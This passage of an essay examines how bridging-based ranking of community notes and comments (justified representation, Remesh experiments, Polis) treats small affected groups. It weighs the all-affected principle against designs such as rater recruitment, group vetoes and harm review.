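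Suppose ten of 100 raters are from the immigrant community in the library example. If the city shows five comments, a group needs 20 people to be guaranteed representation, so the ten have no guarantee even if they all like the same comment and no other. If the city shows ten comments, a group needs only ten people, so the community has a guarantee. But it loses that guarantee if one member doesn't vote, because the other nine are less than a tenth of the 99 remaining raters.

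The guarantee is also weak. All ten members approve of hiring someone who speaks their language, and six of them approve of Sunday opening. If Sunday opening is on the list, the community already counts as represented, so the city doesn't have to show the hiring proposal for them. Revel and colleagues suggest stronger versions of the rule for later work. One of these, extended justified representation, guarantees more only to groups of at least $2n/k$ people, here 20.

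The rule also helps smaller groups only when a platform shows several notes. If it shows a single note under a post, $k$ is 1, and the guarantee covers only a group containing every rater.

### What the rule cost

The platform can still use any score, but it must pick the highest-scoring list that satisfies the rule. Revel and colleagues define the price of justified representation as the best score without the rule divided by the best score with it, so a price of 1 means that the rule doesn't lower the best score. In the example with twelve users, the bridging list scores 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Under the rule, the platform must show each camp's own comment, which leaves one place for a bridging comment and a score of 1/6, so the price is 3.

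This is the worst case for a list of three. Revel and colleagues prove that the price never exceeds $k$ when the score is the minimum approval rate, but that it has no upper limit for some scores that ignore approval, such as a classifier that reads only the text. The price is much lower if the users divide into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve of. With $\gamma$ such groups, one comment for each satisfies the rule, and the platform can fill the other $k-\gamma$ places by score, so the price is at most $k/(k-\gamma)$, or 1.6 for eight comments and three groups.

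In the experiments, the representation rule reduced the scores even less. The data came from two Remesh sessions about campus protests and the right to assemble, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments with the rule and eight without it, using three scores: the number of approvals, the minimum approval rate across left, centre and right, and a text classifier's average rating for seven qualities such as respect, reasoning and nuance.

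| Score | Participants who approved of nothing shown, without the rule | With the rule | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Minimum across political groups | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The classifier is the most direct measure of conversational quality, and its score fell by roughly 15 per cent. This loss came from the algorithm, not the rule. The lists chosen by classifier score alone already satisfied the rule for all ten questions, so the rule did not lower the best possible score. Finding the best list that satisfies the rule is computationally hard in general, so the researchers used a shortcut that first picks comments to cover as many people as necessary and then fills the remaining places by score. A platform could avoid much of this loss by first checking whether the highest-scoring list already satisfies the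 rule.

The bridging score did worse on representation. Its lists satisfied the rule for only five of the ten questions, even though the score took all three political groups into account. For the other five, at least an eighth of the participants agreed on a comment but approved of none of those shown.

These figures are uncertain, partly because participants had voted on only a small share of the comments. The researchers used Remesh's predictions of how each person would have voted, and these may be least accurate for a group with unusual views. The researchers also didn't show the new lists to anyone. With eight places and 300 participants, a group needed 38 people to have a guarantee, so the results show little about groups as small as the one in the library example.

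### Showing what a group likes, removing what harms it

Justified representation can put a comment that the community likes on the list, but it can't remove the ban. The city could satisfy the rule by ranking the ban first and Sunday opening tenth.

Hostile groups get the same guarantee. Suppose ten of 100 residents approve of only one comment, which tells the immigrant families to leave town. If the city lists ten comments, it would have to include that one even if the other 90 residents rejected it and its bridging score was zero.

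A reversed rule would let any $n/k$ people remove a comment instead of securing one. With ten places, the community could then block the ban. But any ten of the 40 residents who don't support Sunday opening could block that too, and only comments with more than 90 per cent approval would survive. A rule based only on numbers treats ten people in danger the same as ten people who dislike noise on Sundays. To protect the community without giving every group of ten a veto, the city would have to name the community as the group being protected.

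The rule guarantees nothing to people outside the pool of voters, because they have approved no comments and so belong to no group. Enlarging the pool can also hurt a small group. If a community of ten votes alongside 990 other people instead of 90, a group needs 100 members instead of ten to be guaranteed a place on a list of ten comments, so the community loses its guarantee. Revel and colleagues leave open whether a platform should count all its users or only those who saw the post.

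### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions that tend to run together here. He is writing about AI systems that would act on the combined ethical views of society, but notes that every method of combining people's views involves the same decisions:

- Standing: whose views count?
- Measurement: how does the system find out what those views are?
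- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time but uses more energy and pollutes more. Only the occupants have standing, not the people who breathe the exhaust, so the car may learn to drive fast however carefully it combines the occupants' wishes. The result also depends on how those wishes are measured, because an environmentalist may drive fast herself and still say that cars should drive slowly. The car would learn one thing by watching her and another by asking her.

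Bridging addresses only aggregation. The Polis product, the note intercept and justified representation are all ways to combine judgments that a platform has already collected from people it has already admitted. X and Meta settle standing, or who gets a say, through their rules for contributors, and they settle measurement by asking whether a note is helpful. A mother in the immigrant community might find a note helpful because it corrects a rumour, but she might also say, if asked, that it will bring strangers to her door.

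Designers can't leave the system to decide who gets a say, because some people must already have a vote before anyone can vote on admitting others. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. If Meta asked its contributors whether the families should be able to rate notes about themselves, the families would have no say in the answer.

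### The all-affected principle

Democratic theory's obvious candidate for deciding standing is the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state this principle and trace it to Roman law, in which what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The main rival principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, illustrates the difference with a government's fishing quota, which binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign ones. The families in the measles example are like the foreign fishermen, because a note on X doesn't require them to do anything but may lead to them losing their jobs.

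The main difficulty, as Goodin argues, is that who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose X has to choose between two notes on the measles post. Publishing the first, which cites the health department, would affect the immigrant families and the person who posted the rumour. The second also names the building where the families live, so publishing it would affect every other tenant as well. X therefore can't identify everyone who should take part in the decision until it knows which note it will publish.

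Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, relative to the status quo. This removes the circularity but makes the group enormous, because somebody also has to decide which options are on the agenda, and almost anything could be. He concludes that the ideal, fully applied, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests a body of international law under which people could be compensated for the effects of other countries' decisions.

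The difficulty is smaller for a single note than for a government. By the time anyone rates a note, its text is written and it can only be shown or hidden, so we can read it and list most of the people either outcome might hurt. The agenda problem remains, though, because the families have no say over a correction that nobody has written.

Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them. In the library example, counting each of the ten members' votes three times would bring the ban down to a tie with Sunday opening. That is a modest weight for someone who would lose the use of the library. But weighting votes breaks Blair and colleagues' anonymity condition, and someone has to set the weight.

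Angell and Huseby also discuss an alternative that doesn't require anyone to decide who is affected. Everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses how to spread it across decisions. Suppose every resident gets 100 votes for 50 comments. If the ten members each cast 20 votes against the ban while everyone else casts two votes on each comment, the ban's approval falls from 72 to 38 per cent. But if the ban's 72 supporters care just as much and also cast 20 votes each on it, its approval rises to 86 per cent.

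### Three designs

People can influence a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray mention giving people the right to speak before a decision and requiring the decision maker to review how it affects them. A bridging system could likewise give affected people a say in three ways.

A bridging system could recruit members of the affected community as ordinary raters. This needs no new formula, and the rating experiments showed that members sometimes notice harm that outsiders miss. But recruitment is much better at stopping a harmful note than at getting a protective one published. In the library example, 13 objectors were enough to keep the demeaning note hidden. With the same threshold, the community would need 60 recruits in the middle of the axis to publish a protective note that only half of the 90 neighbours on each side approve of.

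A platform could instead compute a separate score for the targeted group and hide any note that scores too low, which would give the group a veto. A milder rule would send the note to a reviewer. Revel and colleagues point out that a platform can also choose which groups to build into the bridging score. Including the targeted group would give it the near-veto that a separate cluster has on Polis.

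The platform could instead leave the ratings alone and check each draft for harm separately, as Meta already does for some kinds of harm under its content rules. A reviewer would look for specified dangers, such as details that reveal where someone lives, and could stop the note even if every rater approved it. *Defining the demos* (2012) gives this approach some philosophical support. It argues against extending the vote to everyone with an interest at stake and proposes looking at the limits on what any group may do instead of at who decides. Even Goodin, who would ideally set no limit on who may vote, holds in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that democracy should limit what people vote on. The families' address is plausibly something that no pool of raters, however inclusive, should be able to publish.

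### Blocking accurate criticism

People can dislike a note because it is true. Suppose a later measles outbreak does begin in the community because few of its children are vaccinated, and a volunteer writes a note citing the health department's finding. Of the 90 neighbours, 81 rate it helpful, and all ten members rate it unhelpful. If the members are ordinary raters, the note's intercept is about 0.51 and X publishes it. If they have a veto, the note stays hidden, and parents inside and outside the community miss a warning that could protect their children.

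This serious objection to the veto stems from a weakness in the all-affected principle. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that arguments from the principle don't specify well enough what is wrong with being affected. A scammer has no claim to stop a note that exposes his scam, even though the note affects him more than anyone.

Defenders of a veto can reply that it needn't be absolute. Suppose a panel of five randomly chosen community members judges each note. The table shows how often the panel would block an accurate note that 30 per cent of the community rejects, and a harmful note that 80 per cent rejects.

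| Objections needed to block | Accurate note blocked | Harmful note blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 16% | 94% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 33% |

Requiring three objections works fairly well in both cases. It doesn't help with the vaccination note, because the whole community rejects it. There, the platform would have to ask for reasons as well as votes, and accept only some reasons, such as "this note shows where we live" but not "this note embarrasses us." Somebody outside the group would have to judge whether the reason was true, so the veto would largely become a harm check that members can trigger.

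The all-affected principle may work best here as a tripwire, a modest use that Fung and Gray describe. If a decision hurts people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the investigation may find nothing wrong. A platform could briefly hold a note when members of an affected group object, then release it unless a reviewer confirmed the harm. Even a short delay would mean that many people see the post without the note, since most of a post's audience sees it within hours.

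The harm check handles the vaccination note more easily, because a reviewer can weigh the note's accuracy and its value to other parents. But accuracy can't be a complete defence, because the building's name was accurate too.

### Deciding who counts as affected

The abusive Urdu draft targeted Pakistan's police. If every targeted group had a veto, the police could also hide accurate notes about police violence. A platform could limit the veto to vulnerable groups, but it would then need a list of them, and the groups that most need protection in a country may be the ones its government would remove from it. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers the problem of people manipulating whose values an AI system counts, and a veto would give them more reason to do so.

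Mistakes about who is affected matter much less when the platform only recruits raters, because wrongly inviting someone adds just one vote to a pool of a hundred. The platform can therefore invite people generously and let them say that a post concerns them, without examining every claim. An organised group could abuse this by claiming to be affected in order to bring in its supporters, much like the Telegram campaign against the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. Drawing recruits at random from a larger list of volunteers would make that harder.

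Giving more groups a veto makes it more likely that an accurate note will be blocked. Suppose a note mentions several groups, each with its own panel of five, and 30 per cent of each group rejects the note although it is accurate. If three objections within a panel can block the note, a single panel will block it 16 per cent of the time. With three independent panels, at least one blocks it 41 per cent of the time, and with five, 59 per cent. The platform therefore has to limit how many groups get a veto, and every group it leaves out has a grievance.

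One argument for the harm check is that it needs no list. A reviewer reads a draft and asks whom it would hurt and how, which also avoids most of Goodin's problem of deciding in advance who is affected. But the platform chooses the reviewer, who may share the raters' prejudice or never have heard the insult in question. *Who Should Decide* discusses who should choose a university department's new lecturer, and notes that plausible answers combine members of the university with, possibly, outside experts. A review panel could similarly combine a few members of the targeted group, who know what a phrase means locally, with a few people who have no stake in the note. Anyone could ask the panel to look at a draft. A false claim of harm would waste some of the panel's time, but it wouldn't change the note's score.

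### People who cannot take part

Some affected people can't use any of these designs themselves. The measles rumour may keep young children out of school, and their parents may be offline or afraid to give their names. *Defining the demos* treats this as an objection to the all-affected principle itself, because only agents can vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent.

The usual answer is to have a representative speak for the people affected. Baum calls this measurement by proxy and notes that it reopens the earlier questions, since somebody must choose the proxy and find out what the proxy thinks. Proxies can also be wrong or have interests of their own. The head of a community association might object to the vaccination note because it reflects badly on his leadership, while many of the parents he speaks for would want to read it.

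The damage a representative can do depends on his power. As one rater among a hundred, he can lower a note's intercept by about 0.01, but with a veto on the community's behalf, he can hide the note alone. If he judges correctly what the families want 80 per cent of the time, his veto decisions will be wrong one time in five. Five independent representatives with the same accuracy, deciding by majority, would be right 94 per cent of the time. But representatives from the same small community are rarely independent, and if they all rely on the same few families for information, a majority of five will be hardly more accurate than one representative.

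A platform can reduce this risk by asking representatives for evidence instead of votes. A teacher can report that three pupils have stopped coming to school since the post appeared, and a tenants' group can report threats at the door. Neither has to know what the families think of the note as a whole. A harm check can use such reports directly, but a bridging score can reflect them only if raters read them first. The reports will sometimes be false or exaggerated, but a reviewer can check them, for example by asking the school about attendance, which isn't possible with a vote cast on behalf of people who were never asked.
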